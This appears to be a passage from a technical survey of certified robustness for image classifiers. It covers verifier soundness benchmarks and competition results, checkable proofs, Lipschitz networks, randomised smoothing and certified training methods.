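A false report of robustness is exposed when another tool finds a valid counterexample, but it can go unnoticed if no tool does. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this by planting counterexamples in advance. Its networks were trained to give wrong answers at chosen points and correct, stable answers nearly everywhere else, so that ordinary attacks would miss the chosen points. The original set has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. A verifier that reports robustness for an instance with a planted counterexample is unsound.

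The 2026 competition used a new version with two networks and 60 instances, only some of which had planted counterexamples. SuperSimple's PGD attack found none of them. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and proved 14 instances, but gave an incorrect result on the remaining instance, even though its team had designed the benchmark. Vibecheck found 39 counterexamples and proved 14 instances with no errors.

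Another benchmark translates 100 logic formulas with known answers into networks, using a construction similar to those in NP-hardness proofs. Four tools settled all 100, but the formulas have at most 100 variables, and NP-hardness concerns how solving time grows for much larger ones.

Across the main track, eight of the 13 tools received penalties:

| Tool | Penalties | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
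| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classification, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classification |
| SuperSimple | 14 | All on logic formulas |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distorted digits, 3 on collision avoidance |
| SobolBox | 2 | Both on image generation |
| CORA | 1 | Logic formulas |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The total of 1,135 includes missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Without Agate, the total is 180. Agate's developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that prepared them for submission, and has since fixed it.

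Correct answers that a tool hasn't proved are harder to count, because they still earn full points. SobolBox samples a network's outputs and reports "robust" if the sampled range contains no violation. Its developer acknowledges that these answers are unsound, yet the tool received full marks on two benchmarks.

The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. In earlier years, they accepted inputs that exceeded the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance. One tool could therefore correctly prove a network robust within the limits while another received credit for a counterexample just outside them. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers then ran the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the result did not count as evidence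 against another tool's proof.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that checking counterexamples in one fixed environment is a compromise. Their reference program also rounds, so a counterexample very close to the boundary may pass in one environment and fail in another. Fixing the environment makes the decision repeatable, but it doesn't show which answer is right for other machines.

### Proofs that another program can check

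A verifier can address some of these doubts by producing a proof that a separate, simpler program checks. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that verifiers are complex programs built for speed, so proving their code correct is usually impractical. With a checkable proof, users need to trust only the checker.

The proof follows the branch-and-bound search. It records every split, and for each closed case it supplies a short argument that the case contains no adversarial example. Consider the case of the earlier two-ReLU network in which both ReLUs are on. Its margin is 2.5 − 2x, so an adversarial example would require

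2x ≥ 2.5

But x is at most 1, and multiplying that limit by 2 gives

2x ≤ 2

The two inequalities contradict each other. The verifier had to find the multiplier 2, but the checker only has to multiply and compare. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a list of linear inequalities has no solution, so every closed case can have a proof of this kind.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a checker that goes through the tree of cases and computes such combinations. The checker needs no division, so its arithmetic is more stable. If rounding has led the verifier to close a case wrongly, the check fails at that case and the user gets a warning.

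The difficulty is the size of the proof. A search can settle hundreds of thousands of cases, and each needs its own multipliers. Existing methods also store many intermediate results during the search in case the proof needs them. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes how to remove unnecessary material, which reduces proof size by 37% to 82% on average and checking time by 30% to 88%. Even so, some robust networks probably have no short proof of robustness.

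Proof production also slows the verifier. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), large proofs take up memory, and verifiers have to switch off optimisations that the proof format doesn't support. The paper proposes proving the property for a smaller network that includes all the original's behaviours, and also proving that it includes them. This could give shorter proofs, though the paper describes the method as work in progress.

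The checker can contain errors too. Marabou's original checker was written in C++, and users had no formal assurance that its code or floating-point arithmetic was correct. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, along with formal proofs of the mathematics the new checker uses, including the Farkas lemma.

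That assurance also makes checking slower. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes an earlier version of the checker, in which users could choose between verified data structures and faster ones, and could accept parts of a proof without checking them.

The competition doesn't yet require tools to submit proofs of robustness, although Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Such a rule would expose answers like SobolBox's, which may be right but are unproven. It would address the objection from Szász and colleagues only if the proofs also modelled the rounding on the deployed machine. Otherwise, a checker could correctly confirm that (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 1 while the deployed network computes 0.

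## Do Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing avoid the cost?

A complete verifier takes a trained network and searches for a proof. Two other kinds of defence need no search, because they limit in advance how quickly the classifier's output can change as the input changes. A Lipschitz network builds this limit into its weights, while randomised smoothing creates one by adding noise to the input many times and taking a majority vote of the predictions. Researchers have used both on ImageNet, mostly for guarantees in the ℓ2 distance.

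### A certificate from a single run

Let F(x) be the list of class scores for a picture x. If the scores have a Lipschitz constant of L in the ℓ2 distance, then for any two pictures

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖

where the bars stand for Euclidean length. Suppose an attacker moves the picture by a distance r, which changes the correct class's score by a and a rival's score by b. Then a² + b² is at most L²r². The margin over that rival changes by a − b, and it falls fastest when the correct score drops and the rival's rises by the same amount. The fall is then √2 · L · r, so the answer cannot change within a radius of

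R = margin / (√2 · L)

The picture of a ship in the first section scored 4.1 for "ship" and 3.6 for "truck", a margin of 0.5. If L is 1, the certified radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.354. The smallest change that makes the two scores equal lowers "ship" and raises "truck" by 0.25 each, and its length is √(0.25² + 0.25²), also about 0.354.

Once L is known, computing the certificate takes only the scores from one run of the network. But computing L exactly is NP-hard. Any upper bound on L gives a valid certificate, though a bound 1,000 times too large makes the certified radius 1,000 times too small.

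### Why the simple bound fails on ordinary networks

The easiest upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' constants. For a layer of weighted sums, the constant is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a change to its input. A ReLU has a constant of 1.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is exact only if the change that each layer stretches most comes out in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles its first number and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 4. After ten such pairs, the true constant is still 1 and the product is about a million.

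A large margin is no evidence of robustness without a good bound on L. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary 56-layer network around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin is 10.2 at the image itself and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. For the same image, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24.

### Orthogonal layers and their price

A weight matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW is the identity matrix. A layer with orthogonal weights rotates or reflects its input and preserves the length of every change, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. A stack of these layers also has a constant of exactly 1, so multiplying the layer constants gives the stack's true constant rather than an overestimate.

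Ordinary training does not keep weights orthogonal. Adding a penalty for departing from orthogonality makes them only close to orthogonal. Another method computes orthogonal weights from unrestricted parameters by a fixed formula, which training must evaluate and differentiate through in every layer at every step. Convolutions, which apply the same small grid of weights across a picture, are even harder to make orthogonal. Many methods move them into the frequency domain, which requires two Fourier transforms per layer.

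These layers also restrict what a network can compute. An ordinary network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which multiplies the size of any change by √2, and adding the two ReLU outputs can multiply it by √2 again. The product of the two layers' Lipschitz constants is 2, although |x| never changes faster than x. Scaling both layers down to a Lipschitz constant of 1 gives |x|/2, which halves the margin and the certified radius.

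Designers therefore often replace ReLU with operations that lose less. GroupSort, for instance, sorts small groups of numbers, which preserves the length of the vector each group forms. Brau and colleagues explain that, according to recent theorems, some networks with a constant of 1 can approximate every function with that constant. These include ReLU networks, provided that each layer also adds its input to its output. But the theorems cover only networks with a single output, and nobody knows whether they extend to networks that output a list of class scores.

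Attention doesn't fit the scheme because it has no finite Lipschitz constant. It multiplies numbers that both depend on the input, and the product uv changes at rate v when u changes, where v can be arbitrarily large. Researchers have built substitutes for attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

A small Lipschitz constant L is also useless if the margins are small. Training for certification therefore uses a loss that encourages margins above √2 · L · ε, where ε is the target radius.

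### LipNeXt

Until recently, most Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters, and the gains from making them larger levelled off quickly. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them to two billion parameters by changing how training updates the weights and how the network combines information from different pixels.

An ordinary training step adds a small correction to W, and the result is no longer orthogonal, just as a straight step from a point on a circle leaves the circle. LipNeXt multiplies W by a small rotation instead:

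W_new = W · exp(A), where Aᵀ = −A

The condition on A makes exp(A) orthogonal, so the product is orthogonal too. Computing a matrix exponential exactly takes a lot of computation, but the steps are small in large networks, so a few terms of the series I + A + A²/2 + … are usually accurate enough. This adds at most five matrix multiplications to each update. The neglected terms leave small errors, so the method replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix once per pass through the training data.

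LipNeXt also drops convolutions. A convolution that averages two neighbouring pixels, for example, turns an alternating pattern of 1 and −1 into zeros, so it erases some differences between pictures. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the picture's edges wrapped around, preserves every distance only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the picture and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, some in each of four directions, and uses orthogonal layers to mix the channels. On CIFAR-10, removing the shifts lowered standard accuracy from 85.0% to 62.2%.

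The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. Some models were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

| Parameters | Synthetic pictures | Standard accuracy | Certified at 36/255 (0.14) | Certified at 72/255 (0.28) | Certified at 108/255 (0.42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
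| 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Increasing model size alone did not help at the larger radii. When trained without synthetic pictures, the 256-million-parameter model certified fewer pictures at a radius of 108/255 than the smaller model did, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. After synthetic pictures were added, doubling the size again raised standard accuracy by 4.5 percentage points but certified accuracy at 108/255 by only 0.9 points.

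On ImageNet they trained separate models for two radii, without synthetic pictures. The table includes two earlier Lipschitz networks, LiResNet and BRONet.

| Model | Parameters | Target radius | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet with synthetic pictures | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
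| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At the smaller radius, LipNeXt beats BRONet by only half a percentage point with about 23 times as many parameters, though BRONet was trained on the extra pictures. The gain at radius 1 is much clearer, but the network still misclassifies 59% of unaltered pictures. A network whose output changes this slowly has trouble separating 1,000 classes while keeping wide margins between them.

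The certificate involves no chance, but it depends on a correct value of L. The power method, a common way to estimate a layer's constant, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler and others exploited flaws in the reference code of GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test pictures at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on an even larger share. Brau and colleagues also caution that LipNeXt trains in low-precision arithmetic, so whether its constant is valid depends on rounding throughout the process.

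### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing starts with any base classifier f and builds a new classifier g from it. To classify a picture, g adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and returns the class that f is most likely to give the noisy picture:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability that f(x + noise) = c

Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class, and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g gives the same answer everywhere within an ℓ2 radius of

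R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If there are only two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the radius simplifies to σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 1.28, so the radius is about 0.64.

The two-class proof uses the base classifier that is worst for the defender. Moving the picture by δ moves all its noisy copies by δ, so points far along the direction of δ become more likely and points on the other side become less likely. The worst classifier with a given p_A therefore assigns the rival class to everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ, since those points gain the most probability.

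Only one coordinate now matters, the position along δ, and the noise in that coordinate is an ordinary normal variable. To leave the correct class with probability p_A, the boundary must lie σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) from the original picture. After the attacker moves the picture towards it by a distance r, the correct class has a probability of

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ )

This probability stays above one half as long as r is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). The base classifier could have this flat boundary, so nobody can prove a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

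The proof doesn't depend on the internals of f, so f could be a transformer or a program that isn't a neural network. Smoothing is in effect another way to obtain a Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues point out that Φ⁻¹ of each smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any base classifier. This bound depends only on the noise level σ, so no one has to compute it from the layers.

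### What the votes cost

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the certification program estimates it. The program uses a small number of noisy copies of the input to guess the top class, then a much larger number to calculate a lower bound on p_A at a chosen confidence level. If the bound is one half or less, the program abstains.

The number of copies limits the radius even when every vote agrees. If all n copies receive the same label, the best lower bound on p_A with 99.9% confidence is 0.001 to the power 1/n. Putting this into the theorem gives the largest radius that n copies can certify:

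| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

Going from 100,000 copies to a million takes ten times the computation and raises the limit by 14%. A larger σ raises it with less computation, but the added noise hides more of the image.

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture to certify it. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time, so their sample of 500 pictures needed about 15 hours at each noise level. Newer hardware and running the copies in parallel reduce the time, but each picture still requires 100,000 runs of the base network. Prediction without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of pictures, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

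An attacker can also exploit abstention. The theorem guarantees that the correct class keeps more than half the probability within the radius, but near the edge it may keep only slightly more. A limited number of sampled copies then can't reliably show which class is more likely, so an attacker can make the program abstain often without ever making it choose the wrong class.

Every certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Hu and colleagues argue that this makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that a lower error rate would require many more copies. When the votes are unanimous, though, reducing the error rate a thousandfold, to one in a million, lowers the formula's limit for 100,000 copies only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ, and doubling the number of copies restores it. The number of runs is a more serious obstacle than the chance of error.

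### Removing the noise first

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy pictures because it wasn't trained on any. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy pictures and certified 49% of ImageNet test pictures at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3.

Later researchers put a denoiser in front of the classifier. The theorem still applies, because the denoiser and classifier together count as a base classifier. In 2022 Carlini and others used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser. A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise in many steps, so it has learned to estimate the noise in a picture at every noise level. Their method picks the step whose noise level matches σ and removes all the estimated noise at once. Removing it step by step would take longer and let errors accumulate.

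This lets strong existing classifiers serve as the base. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses this set-up with a classifier that correctly labels 88.6% of noise-free ImageNet validation pictures. But heavy noise erases details, and the denoiser has to guess them. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the denoiser's output moves further from the original picture as σ grows, sometimes far enough to change the classifier's answer.

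Their remedy resembles adversarial training. They draw random noise, adjust it by gradient steps so that the denoised picture misleads the classifier more, and train the classifier on the result. On ImageNet they combined a diffusion model of 552 million parameters with a classifier of 87 million. The table compares their certified accuracy with that of two versions of the 2022 method: the published one, which uses a ready-made classifier, and one whose classifier was further trained on denoised pictures.

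| ℓ2 radius | Ready-made classifier | Trained on denoised pictures | Trained on misleading noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 68% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 54% | 59% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 49% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 30% | 39% | 40% |
| 2.5 | 23% | 32% | 38% |
| 3.0 | 13% | 22% | 29% |

These are the best recent ImageNet figures, but they come from only 100 pictures. With that sample size, a result of 64% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and a five-point lead is a difference of five pictures.

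The tests used 10,000 copies per picture, which limits the radius to 3.2σ. With σ = 0.5 the limit is 1.6, so certifying a radius of 2 or more requires σ = 1. Raising σ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the best method's standard accuracy from 79% to 68%. Certifying a radius of 3 also requires at least 9,997 of the 10,000 copies to receive the same label.

### The dimension limit

An ℓ2 guarantee also covers small ℓ∞ changes, but the conversion is poor for images. Changing all d values of an image by ε moves it an ℓ2 distance of ε√d, so an ℓ2 ball needs at least that radius to contain every ℓ∞ perturbation of size up to ε.

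| Dataset | Values per picture | ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.1 |

The ImageNet results above stop at a radius of 3, which covers an ℓ∞ radius of just under 2/255. LipNeXt's radius of 1 covers less than 1/255, a single step in pixel value. Smoothing with 100,000 copies could reach a radius of 6.1 only if the noise's standard deviation, σ, were at least 1.6 times the whole range from black to white.

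Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might give equally natural guarantees for other distances. For ℓ∞, two results from 2020 rule out most of that hope. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered noise that is independent and identically distributed across pixel values, symmetric and continuous, with variance σ². If the top class has a probability p₁ of at least one half and the runner-up has p₂, the largest ℓ∞ radius that holds for every base classifier with those probabilities is at most

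σ / (2√(2d)) · ( 1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂ )

This shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, just as the radius from Gaussian noise does. The proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of all the pixel values. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the independent noise mostly cancels out in the sum, leaving a standard deviation of about 28. An attacker who raises every value by 8/255 increases the sum by 96, which is too much for the noise to hide, even though the noise is much larger than the change to any single pixel.

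Some natural alternatives are far worse. Kumar and colleagues show that if the noise is uniform between −b and b, the certified ℓ∞ radius is below 2b/d, no matter how one-sided the vote is. Even with b = 1, that is less than 0.17/255 on CIFAR-10.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) allows any noise, including noise that is correlated between pixels. It requires a guarantee at radius ε for every base classifier whenever the top two probabilities differ by more than a fixed gap. The noise distribution must then stay almost the same after any shift the attacker can make, or some base classifier could detect the shift and change its answer. For ℓ∞, this forces the variance of the noise in at least 99% of the pixel values to grow in proportion to d. The paper concludes that using Gaussian noise and dividing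 the ℓ2 radius by √d to get an ℓ∞ radius is almost optimal.

The theorem describes how the required noise grows, but its constants are loose. For a radius of 4/255 on ImageNet and a gap of 0.5, it requires noise with a root-mean-square size of only about 0.3 per pixel value, while Gaussian noise would need a standard deviation of about 9. Noise that works better than Gaussian noise on images of today's size therefore remains possible in principle.

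Higher resolution need not reduce the certified ℓ∞ radius either, because larger pictures can tolerate more noise. Averaging 4-by-4 blocks of pixels in a 224-by-224 picture reduces independent noise by a factor of four. If the block averages are enough to recognise the object, σ can be four times as large as for a 56-by-56 picture. The factor √d is also four times as large, so the certified ℓ∞ radius stays about the same.

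*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) examines which noise is best for a given perturbation set. It derives an optimal shape for the noise, called a Wulff crystal, but the proof covers only pictures whose correct class has a probability barely above one half. For other pictures, the evidence that such noise works well is experimental.

The results of Kumar and Blum apply to certificates that must hold for every base classifier that could produce the observed votes. A certificate that also used the base classifier's weights could avoid these limits, but it would require analysing the network's layers. Smoothing's main advantage is that it doesn't require this analysis.

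Lipschitz networks can target ℓ∞ directly, using a version of the certificate with 2L in place of √2 · L. But orthogonal layers, which preserve ℓ2 length, can increase a change's ℓ∞ size by a factor of up to √d, so a designer would need different layers.

### Choosing between them

*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes Lipschitz methods as faster than smoothing but less flexible and often limited to smaller radii. The recent ImageNet results fit that description.

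| | Lipschitz network | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Special layers, and no standard attention | Any classifier that works on noisy or denoised pictures |
| Network runs per certificate | 1 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Certainty | Certain if the constant and the arithmetic are correct | Small chance of error, chosen in advance |
| Usual distance | ℓ2, which orthogonal layers preserve | ℓ2, with Gaussian noise |
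| Best ImageNet standard accuracy at radius 1 | 41.0% | 79% |
| Best ImageNet certified accuracy at radius 1 | 22.4% | 64% |

The difference in certified accuracy is far larger than the sampling error from 100 pictures. A system that must certify thousands of pictures a second may still have to accept the lower accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, the better method depends on the radius. LipNeXt's largest model has a standard accuracy of 92.7% and certifies 68.6% of images at a radius of 0.28. The smoothed classifier from Hedayatnia and colleagues certifies a similar share, 69.6%, at 0.25, but its standard accuracy is only 75.2%. At larger radii the smoothed classifier certifies more images, with 62.8% at 0.5 compared with LipNeXt's 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.42.

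## How far do certified models fall behind empirically robust ones, and why?

The certificates in the previous section mostly cover the ℓ2 distance, but researchers who test defences by attack have concentrated on ℓ∞. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 118 CIFAR-10 defences, of which 98 were for ℓ∞ attacks. A fair comparison of certified and tested defences needs the same dataset, distance and radius for both. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a narrower gap between certified and tested defences, but its certificates cover ℓ2 changes while its strongest attacks make ℓ∞ changes.

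### The best results side by side

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one. In April 2026 the top-ranked defence on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 was a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). RobustBench has no ranking at 2/255, so the tested network at that radius comes from *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025).

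Most of the certified results come from CNN-7, a seven-layer convolutional network. Ladner and colleagues list several versions used in the 2026 verification competition, and Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma trained others in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026). The highest certified accuracy at 8/255 comes from SortNet, a different design, in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023). The network tested for TinyImageNet is from De Palma.

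| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Network and training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | WideResNet-28-10, adversarial | 89.02% | 76.14% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7, certified | 83.54% | – | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, adversarial | 93.68% | 73.71% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet, certified | about 55% | – | 41.78% |
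| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7, certified | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7, adversarial | 47.18% | 34.17% | – |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7, certified | 41.89% | – | 28.35% |

At 8/255, the best certified model's certified accuracy is 32 percentage points below the best accuracy under attack, and its standard accuracy is about 39 points lower than the empirically robust model's. At 2/255, the gaps are 10 points in robust accuracy and 5 in standard accuracy. The true robustness gap at 2/255 is probably wider, because few researchers have tried to set records for accuracy under attack at that radius. Every change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the model with the best accuracy under attack at 8/255 must be at least as robust at 2/255, and is probably much more robust.

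The networks at 8/255 differ greatly in size and training data. The leader has 94 layers and about 365 million parameters, an estimate extrapolated from shallower networks of the same width. It trained on 300 million synthetic images as well as CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Melis and colleagues' CNN-7 has seven layers and trained only on the standard CIFAR-10 set.

Adversarial training also lowers standard accuracy somewhat, but by much less. Bunzel gives 99.5% as the best standard accuracy of any CIFAR-10 model, while the ten most robust models at 8/255 average 93.65%. The best certified networks at that radius are about 45 points below 99.5%.

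Certified accuracy has also improved more slowly than accuracy under attack. RobustBench lists a convolutional network from 2020 with a proved robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255, only 3.6 points below the best CNN-7 result of 2026. The leading accuracy under attack has risen from 65.87% to 73.71% since October 2020.

There is no close comparison for ImageNet. The top model in Bunzel's list has a standard accuracy of 78.80% and an accuracy of 62.12% under AutoAttack at a radius of 4/255. De Palma's certified networks use ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and a radius of 1/255. They have an average standard accuracy of 28.62% and a certified accuracy of 14.12%.

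### Training on interval bounds

A verifier can do little with an ordinary adversarially trained network. De Palma's branch-and-bound verifier, with up to ten minutes per picture, certified 1.2% of 500 CIFAR-10 pictures at 2/255 for one such CNN-7, and none at 8/255 for another. Certified training therefore includes the bounds in the training loss. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the margins:

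L = log( 1 + Σ over j ≠ y of exp(−m_j) )

Here m_j is the score of the correct class y minus the score of class j. Interval training replaces each m_j with the lower bound that interval bound propagation gives for the whole perturbation set. Since the loss rises as margins fall, the resulting loss L_IBP is at least as high as the loss on any allowed picture. The adversarial training loss L_PGD uses one attacked picture, so it can't exceed the worst case:

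L_PGD ≤ worst-case loss ≤ L_IBP

In the two-ReLU network from earlier, the lowest margin is 0.5, but the interval bound on it is −1.5. With two classes, the true worst-case loss is log(1 + e^−0.5), about 0.47, while L_IBP is log(1 + e^1.5), about 1.70. Training on L_IBP would therefore penalise this network as if it had an adversarial example, even though it has none.

Training can lower this penalty by making the network simpler. Suppose one layer computes x + y and x − y, and the next adds them to get 2x. If an attacker can change each input by up to ε, the result changes by at most 2ε, but interval arithmetic gives a bound of 4ε. Shrinking the weights on y to zero removes this error, but also removes information about y that other neurons might need. Melis and colleagues cite work by Mao and others showing that interval training tightens networks' interval bounds, but that too much of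 this regularisation worsens the trade-off between standard and certified accuracy.

### Blending attacks with bounds

Newer methods use the interval bound in moderation. MTL-IBP, the method behind the competition's CNN-7 networks, takes a weighted average of the two losses:

L_MTL-IBP = (1 − α) · L_PGD + α · L_IBP

Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives interval training. For the two-ReLU network, α = 0.1 gives a loss of about 0.60 if PGD finds the lowest margin, which is much closer to the true worst-case loss of 0.47 than to the interval loss of 1.70.

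Several other methods combine attacks with interval bounds. CC-IBP averages the margins from the two before computing the loss. SABR computes interval bounds over a small box around the adversarial image instead of the whole perturbation set. TAPS uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest.

None of these blended losses is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss doesn't prove that the network is robust. The final guarantee still holds because a sound verifier checks the finished network separately. But verification is harder, since the verifier's bounds are looser for such a network than for one trained purely with interval bounds.

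The table shows the change from interval training to MTL-IBP. Melis and colleagues took its figures from a benchmark that trains both methods in the same software.

| Dataset and radius | Interval training: standard | Interval training: certified | MTL-IBP: standard | MTL-IBP: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.49% | 55.99% | 78.82% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51% | 35.28% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
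| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.77% | 19.82% | 35.97% | 27.73% |

At the two smaller radii, standard and certified accuracy both rose by about 8 points or more, which is strong evidence that interval training had been over-regularising. At 8/255, standard accuracy rose by almost 6 points but certified accuracy hardly changed, so over-regularisation explains much less of the gap in certified accuracy there.

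The best weight on the interval loss can be very small. Melis and colleagues varied this weight, α, from 0.05 to 0.0005 for their own method on TinyImageNet. As α fell, standard accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once the bounds had too little influence to keep the network verifiable.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

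Training with tighter bounds has usually made the results worse, although it should help if loose bounds distort training. Melis and colleagues note that networks trained on linear relaxations, which are tighter than intervals, consistently do worse than those trained on intervals. They cite an explanation by Jovanović and others (2022), who found that tighter relaxations make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise.

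CROWN's rule for choosing lines illustrates the problem. For an unstable neuron with an input between L and U, CROWN often uses a lower line of slope 1 if U is greater than −L, and slope 0 otherwise. If L is −1, raising U from 0.99 to 1.01 changes the slope from 0 to 1 and drops the lower bound on the neuron's output from 0 to −1. The interval lower bound is 0 in both cases. A tiny change in the weights can therefore make CROWN's bound jump, and the gradient used in training doesn't reflect such jumps.

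A bound that works well for verifying a trained network can therefore work poorly for training one, so most current methods train with interval bounds and then verify with tighter bounds and branch-and-bound search.

Other researchers have tried to make tight bounds easier to train on. One reason to try is that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions, according to evidence De Palma cites. One remedy, Gaussian loss smoothing, replaces the loss with its average over small random changes to the weights. In the example above, some of those changes would put U above 1 and others would put it below, so the average loss would change gradually instead of jumping.

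### Learning from adversarially trained teachers

Two methods published in 2026 train a CNN-7 student to imitate an adversarially trained teacher of the same design. The teacher is accurate and resists attacks but is nearly impossible to certify. Both methods use an interval bound to keep the student verifiable.

Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, compares the two networks' class probabilities:

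L = (1 − α) · KL( teacher(x) ‖ student(x_adv) ) + α · L_IBP

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one list of probabilities differs from another. The student receives an attacked version of the picture and learns to match the teacher's answer to the original.

Teacher probabilities also give the student a finite target margin, whereas with ordinary labels the adversarial loss keeps falling as the margin grows. If the teacher gives "ship" a probability of 0.8 and "truck" 0.1, the best margin between them is log(0.8/0.1), or about 2.08. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother.

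De Palma's method, CC-Dist, compares features, the numbers that enter the network's last layer. It adds this penalty to the CC-IBP loss:

β · Σ over i of max( (l_i − t_i)², (u_i − t_i)² )

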